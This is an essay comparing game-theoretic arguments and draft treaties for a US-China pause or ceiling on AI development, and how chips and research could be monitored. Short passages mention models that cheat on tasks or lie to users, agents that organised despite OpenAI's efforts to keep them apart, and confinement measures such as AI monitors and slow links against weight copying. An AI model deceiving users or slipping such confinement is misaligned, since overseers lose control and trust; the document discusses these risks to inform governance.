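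He does not assign values to these world orders, but doing so shows when each game applies. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, its own order at 1, its rival's order at v, and the shared order at (1 + v)/2, halfway between its own and its rival's. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| You | Rival | Value to you | If v = 0 | If v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
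| Hold back | Holds back | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Rush | Holds back | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rush | Rushes | 0.25 + 0.2v | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Hold back | Rushes | 0.4v | 0 | 0.20 |

When v is 0, living under the rival is as bad as extinction, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is better whether the rival holds back (0.50 against 0.45) or rushes (0.25 against 0). When v is 0.5, rushing is still the best reply to a rival that rushes, but holding back is the best reply to one that holds back, as in a stag hunt. The change comes where

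0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5

which is true when v is above about 0.11. A government would need to think the rival's world order only about a ninth as good as its own, on a scale where extinction is zero, to prefer restraint once it was sure of the other side.

Holding back may be the better choice even if the rival rushes. Carlsmith points out that a second project can add to the danger, because either one may fail when the other does not. If both countries built a superintelligence and the two could fail independently, the chance that both went well would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. At v = 0.5, rushing too would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back.

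In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the United States and China, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In their worked example, this conclusion depends on several assumptions, and a government could reject any of them.

### What would break the example

The percentages are invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on the one for mutual restraint. If slowing down together reduced the risk only to 40%, a government would need to value the rival's order at more than 0.67 to prefer restraint. If the risk stayed at 50% or higher, no government that preferred its own order would hold back. The case for a treaty therefore still depends on whether researchers can use the extra time to reduce the risk.

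A government may also doubt the danger. If it thought that building first carried a 5% risk of extinction and that a slowdown would remove that risk entirely, it would still rush unless it valued the rival's order at more than 0.9. If it saw no risk and thought itself more likely than not to win, it would prefer an open race to a mutual slowdown. Carlsmith notes that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would welcome a binding agreement.

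Another government may believe in the danger but care more about the rivalry. If it thinks living under its rival would be no better than human extinction, its v is 0 or less, and in the example it always rushes. Alberto reports that Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The remark expresses rivalry, but it doesn't show how much risk of extinction he would accept to win.

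Doubt about the other side's honesty can break the agreement even if both governments want it. At v = 0.5, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival is also holding back. At v = 0.2, the figure rises to 84%. More hostile governments therefore need much better evidence of each other's compliance, and their ability to detect cheating depends on monitoring.

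Predictions of cheating can also be self-fulfilling. If each government announces that the other will obviously cheat, both have reason to rush. Carlsmith concludes that credible signs of willingness to cooperate can make cooperation more likely, but he does not claim that countries would slow down without any enforcement.

The example gives each country an equal share in the outcome, but a real agreement might keep the leading country ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to push China towards a mutual deal. In the example, such a threat reduces the value of rushing, whereas a more equal agreement makes restraint more attractive.

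### A deal that enforces itself

The worked example has only one round, so neither country can respond to what the other has done. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a race with many rounds. In the model, the leading state shares some of its AI knowledge, and the state behind it stops its own research. This arrangement is based on the bargain in which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that give up nuclear weapons.

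In each round, either state can fund research that may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, rewards the winner in every later round and harms the loser. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares one older piece of knowledge each time it discovers something new, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

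Stafford and Trager found that this threat can keep both sides to the deal without a world authority, but often only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. In one of their examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would rather try to win if it is only one behind, and the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything if the gap is three or more.

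Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager made losing only a quarter as bad in that example, the deal failed at every gap, because the leader had too little to fear from a race. Paying the laggard to stay out can fail for a similar reason. While the laggard does no research, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the money and races while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge with the laggard instead keeps it close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word.

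In Stafford and Trager's model, a deal can work without perfect monitoring. In one version, the laggard could do secret research while still receiving the leader's technology, at the risk that an accident would expose it. In some cases the laggard did better by cheating, so the leader would not make a deal. In others, such as when the breakthrough was likely to be far off or accidents would be very harmful, the laggard did not gain by cheating. In another version, the laggard could not see the leader's discoveries, but a fixed schedule for sharing could still work. Stafford and Trager nevertheless expect that real states would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

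Their result offers some hope for agreements between rivals, but it gives only limited support to a treaty that slows AI. The deal takes the laggard out of the race but doesn't slow the leader, who keeps researching. The laggard gives up the main prize and accepts second place, which Goldstein and Salib say China will refuse to do. In the model, transformative AI is also just a prize for the winner, with no chance that it kills everyone. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such a deal may not go far enough for the most dangerous technologies, and that a total ban on some research may be better.

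### Would rivals break any agreement?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that no government that understood the threat would refuse to sign a treaty, or sign one and build superintelligence anyway. Many people expect some government to do one or the other. According to the companion, those who expect cheating are imagining a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, odds that a reckless leader might accept. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. They point out that North Korea developed nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, because its leaders do not want to die.

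The comparison works only if leaders see building superintelligence as like using a nuclear weapon. A government that expected to control the system would see building it as like acquiring a nuclear weapon, which North Korea did despite the rules. The argument therefore depends on persuading governments that the danger is real. A 50% risk is enough in the worked example, so they would not have to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but the leading governments have shown little sign of believing the risk is even that high.

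Yudkowsky and Soares rely on other governments to deter one that remains unconvinced. If the major powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, and would use force if necessary, even a sceptical leader would probably not want to test them. The threat could deter a small state, but it is harder to apply to the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a war between great powers.

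Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to approve it. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told Shapira that he expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. Trump would then need to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris says the technology to check this reliably does not yet exist.

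## What would a treaty oblige states to do?

Harris expects two presidents to strike a deal directly, but even that deal would need terms that officials on both sides could apply. Several groups have written such terms. Andrea Miotti's 2023 compute cap and a 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop the development of more capable systems. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let development continue under a ceiling that rises over time.

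### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a template of fourteen articles, based partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prohibit any system, military or civilian, trained with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer could go ahead with a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP if it showed that it was following safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute was used to train them.

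Miotti accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a system can do. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and he expected them to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. At the rate of progress Carlsmith cites, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² within about four and a half years just to hold the capability of permitted systems steady. Each reduction would bring smaller developers under the ban.

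The enforcement terms are weak. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, protect whistleblowers, and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The draft sets no penalties, and states would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would promise only to negotiate in good faith about setting up an agency to check compliance, although that agency would adjust the thresholds and could eventually lift the cap.

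Some of the wording is also outdated. The draft counts 32-bit operations, so a developer that trained a model in 8-bit arithmetic, as some now do, could claim that much of the work fell outside the limit.

### A halt on training and research

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think might take decades.

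Scher and colleagues use the same upper limit as Miotti, which would bar anyone from training a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would do enormous damage. The parties could change both limits during the negotiations or afterwards.

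To make the limits enforceable, states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and bring them together in monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster is a poor way to carry out a prohibited run. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so the chip rule alone would not stop someone from doing a run of that size without the required approval.

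People could keep using existing AI services, because running a finished model, known as inference, would remain legal. Inspectors at each facility would check that the chips were being used for inference and not to train new models. At first, the inspectors would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections and permit a wider range of uses.

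Miotti's draft is stricter here because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the cap, as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, at an estimated 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. A state that adopted Miotti's wording now would have to forbid people to keep their existing copies of these models, whereas the MIRI draft would let people keep running them.

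The research restrictions are the most unusual part of the MIRI draft. Miotti proposed to handle algorithmic progress by continuing to lower the cap. Scher and colleagues would also have states prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include new ways of spreading a training run over many small clusters. Inspectors would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

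These restrictions would be hard to keep narrow, although Scher and colleagues describe them as narrowly targeted. A more efficient training method makes a translation service cheaper to build, but it also makes superintelligence easier to reach. Officials would have to decide which improvements researchers could work on, with little to guide them beyond their own judgement.

Enforcement would begin with inducements. States that joined would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while export controls would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from states that did not. The coalition could then turn to sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt the forbidden project itself, which could mean anything from sabotage by hackers to an air strike.

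The coalition would apply these measures even to states that had never signed, which goes well beyond an ordinary treaty. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because a halt that covered only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

They acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They also accept that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. They judged the terms sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted them in 2025, but warned that later advances could make the terms less effective.

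### Development under a shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a story, *AI 2040*, about what would happen year by year if the United States and China made a deal in 2029. Supplements explain how the deal would work. The six authors recommend this course but do not predict that governments will take it. They chose a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe a plausible future in which they succeed. The disadvantage is that diplomats would still have to turn the story into treaty clauses.

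The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not one of the six, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would also locate all existing chips, then move both old and new chips to licensed data centres that each side could audit. These terms resemble the MIRI draft, but their purpose is different, because companies would keep using the data centres to train more capable models.

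ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China pause developing new models, while people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium to manage AI. From 2030 to 2035 the members allow AI to improve in steps until it matches the best human experts. They hold it at that level until 2039, while researchers work on alignment, and relax the limits from 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

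Plan A's main limit is a ceiling on what AI systems can do. China and the United States raise it at the same time and by the same amount, and existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below it. A capability ceiling addresses the danger more directly than a compute cap, and better methods do not weaken it in the same way. However, it is harder to apply. Inspectors can estimate the compute in a training run beforehand, but they can measure a model's abilities only after it exists, and a capable model might hide some of them.

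Plan A would also require companies to publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects publication to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. It would also help other companies catch up, and the six authors want dozens of them to reach the frontier.

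Each side could punish a breach directly, so a government that broke the deal would risk losing the chips it needed to profit from doing so. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Scher and colleagues would aim their harshest measures at any forbidden project, wherever it was, while Plan A relies more on the two strongest parties deterring each other.

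Some of the later obligations go far beyond AI development. In the story, the economy roughly doubles every year, and a country that grew a little faster than its rival could soon overpower it. The parties therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that they all monitor. Around 2040, once they are confident that their AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of taking power by force. Human governments still make ordinary policy. Accepting this would mean abandoning the position Bessent announced in November, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

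Plan A also keeps the AI companies privately owned, and one reader of the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that this could last. He argued that a government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous enough to need a deal with China would be more likely to take over the companies, and that American law already gives it ways to do so.

### The terms side by side

| | Compute cap (2023) | MIRI agreement (2025) | Plan A (2026) |
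|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Any system above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Systems above a shared capability ceiling; chips outside audited sites |
| Permits | Systems from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, with safeguards | Existing AI services; training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval; smaller runs freely | Existing AI services; new and more capable models below the ceiling |
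| AI research | No general ban | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Companies must publish frontier research |
| Enforcement | National law; reports to the UN Security Council | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans, then disruption | Mutual audits; threat to destroy a violator's compute |
| How long | Until an agency finds that it can build superintelligence safely | Until development is safe, perhaps decades | About ten years from the deal |
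| Leaves open | Penalties; the powers and form of the agency | How to tell dangerous research from harmless research | How to judge that a higher ceiling is safe |

The MIRI draft and Plan A both require the United States to give up its lead. Alexander thinks this makes Chinese agreement plausible, since a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. Giving up the lead would also answer Goldstein and Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place. An American government that wanted to stay ahead would have reason to reject both proposals.

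### Why MIRI would stop

The case for a complete halt rests on how little anyone knows about alignment. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, can align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, no official could reliably tell a safe increase in the ceiling from a fatal one. Under a halt, officials would not need to make that judgement because they would refuse every increase. Plan A would require them to make it repeatedly between 2030 and 2040, and a single bad mistake might be impossible to reverse.

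As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that their developers tried to prevent, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before any system can automate AI research, because progress after that point might be too fast to control. Plan A would let development continue to about that level, with millions or even billions of expert-level systems at work.

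Alexander answers that these systems would not have to be fully aligned. They would run in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and alert people to anything suspicious. The data centres' network connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. He agrees that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan delays building one until alignment is solved.

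The July attack gives some reason to doubt that such confinement would work. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to organise, even though they were much less capable than the systems Plan A would confine. However, OpenAI was running them under reduced safeguards, in a race with its competitors. Data centres built for confinement should do better, though nobody has tested one against a system as capable as the best human experts.

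### Why the AI Futures Project would keep going

The main argument against a long halt is that the agreement would probably not last. Alexander notes that the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lapsed after a few decades, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI treaty collapsed after a halt, the race would resume with researchers knowing little more about controlling advanced systems than they did at the start. Under Plan A, they would at least have spent the time studying more capable systems and using them for alignment research.

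One of Plan A's six authors estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that such a deal would collapse or be badly weakened within five years, but stresses that the figure is uncertain. If the risk stayed at that rate, a deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years in good condition, which is about as long as Plan A needs. It would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 25 years, so a halt of several decades would be unlikely to hold. The risk might fall as the parties came to trust the inspections or as better AI helped to monitor the deal, but it could also rise as the stakes grew.

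If Plan A collapsed in 2036, the rivals would already have expert-level AI and far more chips than today, so the remaining race to superintelligence could be very short. They would have further to go if a halt collapsed. Plan A is therefore the better choice only if the extra alignment research outweighs the danger of starting that race closer to superintelligence. People who doubt that AI can do the hardest parts of this research have good reason to prefer a halt.

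Secret projects also limit how long a treaty could work. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But in *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them.

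Technical progress outside the treaty may be the most serious problem for a long halt. As chips and methods improve, a university's equipment might be enough to train a dangerous system, and no government could then be sure that others were complying. Alexander thinks preventing this entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic growth, so he would rather end the halt within a few decades. Scher and colleagues accept some of these interventions, including limits on research, as necessary for a halt. A longer halt would probably need more control over ordinary computing and research.

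### Secret research or public research?

As soon as the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one critic argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers remained free to publish, because somebody would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He noted that much of the field's progress has come from sharing ideas openly, as Google researchers did in 2017 when they published the design behind today's language models. He would prefer to ban AI research altogether. Failing that, he would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and have the United States and China post officials in each other's laboratories.

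One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to assess the dangers of AI and companies' safety claims. But he was open to stricter limits if governments had the will and could reduce these harms. Another participant argued that secrecy would not solve the problem if researchers found a very efficient method, because both governments would learn of it through their officials and each could then run a superintelligence without the other's knowledge. The critic agreed that this would still probably end in extinction, and hoped only that secrecy would delay the discovery.

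Plan A would try to slow algorithmic progress while allowing a great expansion of compute. This is a weakness, because if someone did find a much better method, there would be far more chips to run it on. One participant in the discussion would instead tightly restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly. He thought that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

### How far apart are they?

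The AI Futures Project is less opposed to a halt than its main recommendation suggests. Its scenario includes a halt, called Plan S, as an alternative, and in the discussion an author called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the choice may depend on how optimistic someone is about the future of a deal between the United States and China. Other critics would not accept a rising ceiling even if the deal held. One objection that thezvi collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that alignment is too hard for anything short of a full pause to work.

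Governments could act before settling all of this. Both groups would first stop new frontier training, leave existing services running, locate the world's chips and place them under inspection. The two countries could agree to these steps for a year or two and decide later whether to raise the ceiling. They would have to decide sooner what to do about research, because no later agreement can make a method secret again once companies have published it.

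## How far would monitoring have to reach?

The objection that a treaty would concentrate power depends partly on how much monitoring the treaty needs, which in turn depends on what it limits and how long it has to last. Inspectors would have little power over most people's lives if they only had to count chips in large buildings, but they would have far more power if they also had to read researchers' notes.

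### Why start with chips

Anyone can copy data or a training method, but only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that make the newest ones. These plants need highly specialised lithography machines. By tracking both the plants and the machines, governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

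Most AI chips end up in sites that are easy to detect. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Chipmakers also keep records of their customers, so inspectors could trace many of the chips in smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart would rely on tracking AI chips and use searches for secret data centres only as a supplement. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips. A search might find a site with more than 50,000 chips, but a smaller one looks much like any other data centre from a distance. Inspectors would therefore do better to count chips as they leave the factory and track them afterwards.

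American export controls show how well restrictions on chips work when only one side wants them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. But records can at least reveal that chips are missing. In one alleged case, a cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the cloud company's sites.

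A treaty should do better than US efforts to stop the trade in these chips. Selling them is legal inside China, and officials there have little reason to help the United States. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to account for the chips. But a government that intended to cheat would not help inspectors find the chips it had hidden.

### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart, researchers at MIRI, asked how the United States and China could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They wanted measures strong enough to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Most of the methods they reviewed would need years more development.

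| Method | What it would show | Readiness, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Where the declared chips are | Less than a year |
| Inspections, seals and cameras | That the chips are there and stay there | Possible now, but politically difficult |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether people know of a hidden project | Established in other fields |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips can serve users but cannot efficiently train a large model together | Probably small changes to existing technology |
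| Secure location signals from chips | Where a chip is, without a visit | At least two years |
| Tamper-proof processors added to chips | Where a chip is and, in some designs, what it is doing | One to two years, then about a year to install |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That a data centre did the work it reported | Needs a facility that both sides trust |
| Testing another country's model | What the model can do | Basic versions soon, but the tests themselves are immature |

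These estimates are two years old, but the technology does not seem much closer. In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), Scott Alexander still put the equipment for monitoring data centres one to two years away.

Secure chips might eventually let governments monitor a rival's data centres from a distance. Until those chips are ready, governments could send in inspectors with cameras, who can already confirm the same information. An early treaty would therefore be more intrusive than a later one with the same rules, and companies would have more reason to fear that inspectors would take their secrets.

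Locating a chip does not show what it is doing. To check that, a data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could re-run samples in a facility both governments trusted. They would then calculate whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden run.

Under the low limits in the MIRI draft, a large data centre would need very little unexplained chip time to carry out a training run at the limit. The draft caps training at 10²⁴ operations, which would take an H100 working at half speed about 560,000 hours. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of those hours to rule out a run at the limit. If the limit were 100 times higher, they would have to account for about a quarter.

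### Monitoring people, workplaces and records

Chip controls do not stop people from finding better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on some research, but does not settle which research to ban. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. The count could be as low as a few thousand if it covers only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer.

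To find secret projects, Scher would rely most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could copy this and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country overseeing to prevent abuse.

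International inspectors might also search homes, offices and computers. One safeguard would be to require approval from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none has ever done so. Scher also considers sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening people.

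Companies and laboratories doing permitted work similar to what the treaty banned would have to declare themselves, and inspectors could then work there full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software on researchers' work devices could record what they did. If that proved too easy to avoid, researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones or computers.

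They would also have to open their records. Scher proposes that they register research plans in advance, submit results before publication and keep notes for inspectors. An AI system could read all their code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would. But both governments would have to trust that system, and inspectors would have to know it had seen all the code.

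Even with all this, some research would be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

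Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so a new method is less useful until someone has tried it on a larger scale. Inspectors could therefore look for new methods by reviewing the code for training runs in monitored data centres. They might miss the invention of a method but still catch someone using it for a large run.

AI systems may do much of this research by the time a treaty takes effect. Monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but a secret project would then need only chips, not human experts who might reveal it. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem and is uncertain how well governments could enforce a research ban. He also warns that officials could use some of his measures for political repression.

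### How soon could a small project catch up?

Better methods make small stocks of chips more dangerous every year. Suppose the leading developer stops completely, while a secret project carries on with a fraction f of the leader's compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every H months, the project reaches the level at which the leader stopped after

t = H × log₂(1/f)

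months. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the project needs methods ten times as efficient, which takes about 3.3 halvings. With a hundredth, it needs about 6.6.

The eight-month halving time that Carlsmith uses has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a faster but uncertain estimate of a sixfold gain each year, or a halving about every 4.6 months.

| Rate of progress | Project with 10% of the leader's compute | Project with 1% |
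|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Sixfold gain every year | 15 months | 31 months |

The same progress would steadily widen the inspectors' task. If a training run takes 100,000 chips when the treaty begins, and the compute it needs halves every eight months, the same run would take 1,000 chips after about four and a half years and ten after about nine. By then, inspectors would have to look for equipment that fits in a cupboard, rather than monitor a few enormous data centres as they did at the start.

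The table probably overstates the speed of a secret project under a strict treaty, because it assumes that methods keep improving as fast as they did when thousands of researchers were working openly with plentiful compute. But Carlsmith notes that automated research could make up for some of the lost people and chips. The table also shows only when a project would reach the level at which the leader stopped. If that level was safe at the time, the danger would begin as the project moved past it.

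### Where the estimate of more than a decade comes from

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, its researchers say they think a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If the halving time is eight months, the formula implies that a project with 1.5% of a frozen leader's compute would catch up in about four years.

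The gap would be even wider for a secret project competing with a single company, because the 1.5% is a share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts world compute at about 20 million H100-equivalents and says OpenAI used at least about a tenth of that at the end of 2025. The hidden chips would equal 300,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's compute, and the project would catch up in less than two years.

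Much of the difference comes from what the secret project has to achieve. In the formula, it only has to match a leader that has stopped advancing. Under Plan A, the legal companies keep improving and adding chips, so a project that matched their 2029 models in 2033 would still be behind. It would have to get far enough ahead of them to overpower other countries. The AI Futures Project's estimate is therefore little reassurance about a long halt, in which the leaders would stop advancing.

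The AI Futures Project also assumes slower progress in methods. Plan A limits new methods because, unlike chips, they can leak to a secret project. Suppose a secret project had 1.5% of the compute and only had to match a leader that had stopped advancing. For that to take ten years, the compute needed for a given capability would have to halve only about every 20 months. That halving time is two and a half times as long as Carlsmith's figure and beyond the slow end of its interval.

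The share of chips a government could hide is also uncertain. A reader discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quoted the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of world compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides are competent. The 1.5% figure is therefore cautious under the team's own assumptions, although smugglers have already moved about twice that share into China against American rules.

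The same reader pointed out that the team's middle estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, might be enough to match the processing power of more than a million human brains. The figure for the brain is uncertain, but it is fair to ask how much a secret project could do with a far better method. A team member replied by citing the plan's limits on methods, and added that these projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to accelerate its own development.

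### Three levels of intrusion

Monitoring chips and data centres would affect the fewest people. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which also require registration and inspections, as well as secure storage. He guesses that the AI chip industry, now about as strictly regulated as the average American industry, would become more strictly regulated than 95% of them.

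Ordinary people could keep their phones and laptops without a licence. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to use secretly. If production of these devices were on track to double, governments might tax them or require chips that cannot train AI.

Some chip rules already exist. Alexander lists several that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026, including checks on buyers' identities and independent tests of chips. They came with a decision to consider licences for selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). But Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China stop the work in any licensed data centre, a kind of control that no medicine regulator gives a foreign government.

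Monitoring what people do with compute goes further, and how far depends on the treaty's rules. If a treaty only limits large training runs, inspectors can concentrate on the companies that do them. If it also forbids people to use AI for certain research, somebody has to examine the questions they ask AI and the answers they receive. Scher proposes automated screening, which many companies already use to catch other misuse. To be confident it worked, inspectors would need nearly every relevant group of chips to run it, so the screening would reach almost everyone who uses AI.

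Under Plan A, consumer services would keep no user data. But the plan would ban companies from training new models whose weights anyone can download, which Astral Codex Ten accepts as a real loss of freedom. Governments would not search people's computers for existing models.

Monitoring research would mean watching people's work, notes and conversations, including at places that own hardly any chips. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require surveillance "much scarier" than effective control of compute. He is more hopeful about a government enforcing a ban on such research at home, since governments already forbid some kinds of weapons research. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime could cut the total effort to between 1 and 10% of its former level. But such a law would not show the United States whether the Chinese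 government was running its own project.

Whether monitoring has to cover algorithmic research depends largely on how long the treaty has to last. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could rely on compute controls for at least a few years, especially if the limits became stricter as methods improved. He considers the difficulty of checking algorithmic research a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a halt of several decades.

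## What does the Antarctic Treaty show?

A halt of several decades would have to outlast many changes of government, as the Antarctic Treaty has done. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959, and it took effect in 1961. Since then nobody has mined the continent or fought a war over it. But only 29 states can vote on its rules, and the original twelve hold their votes permanently. The treaty is therefore relevant to both the hope that rivals can restrain themselves and the fear that a few of them would end up in charge.

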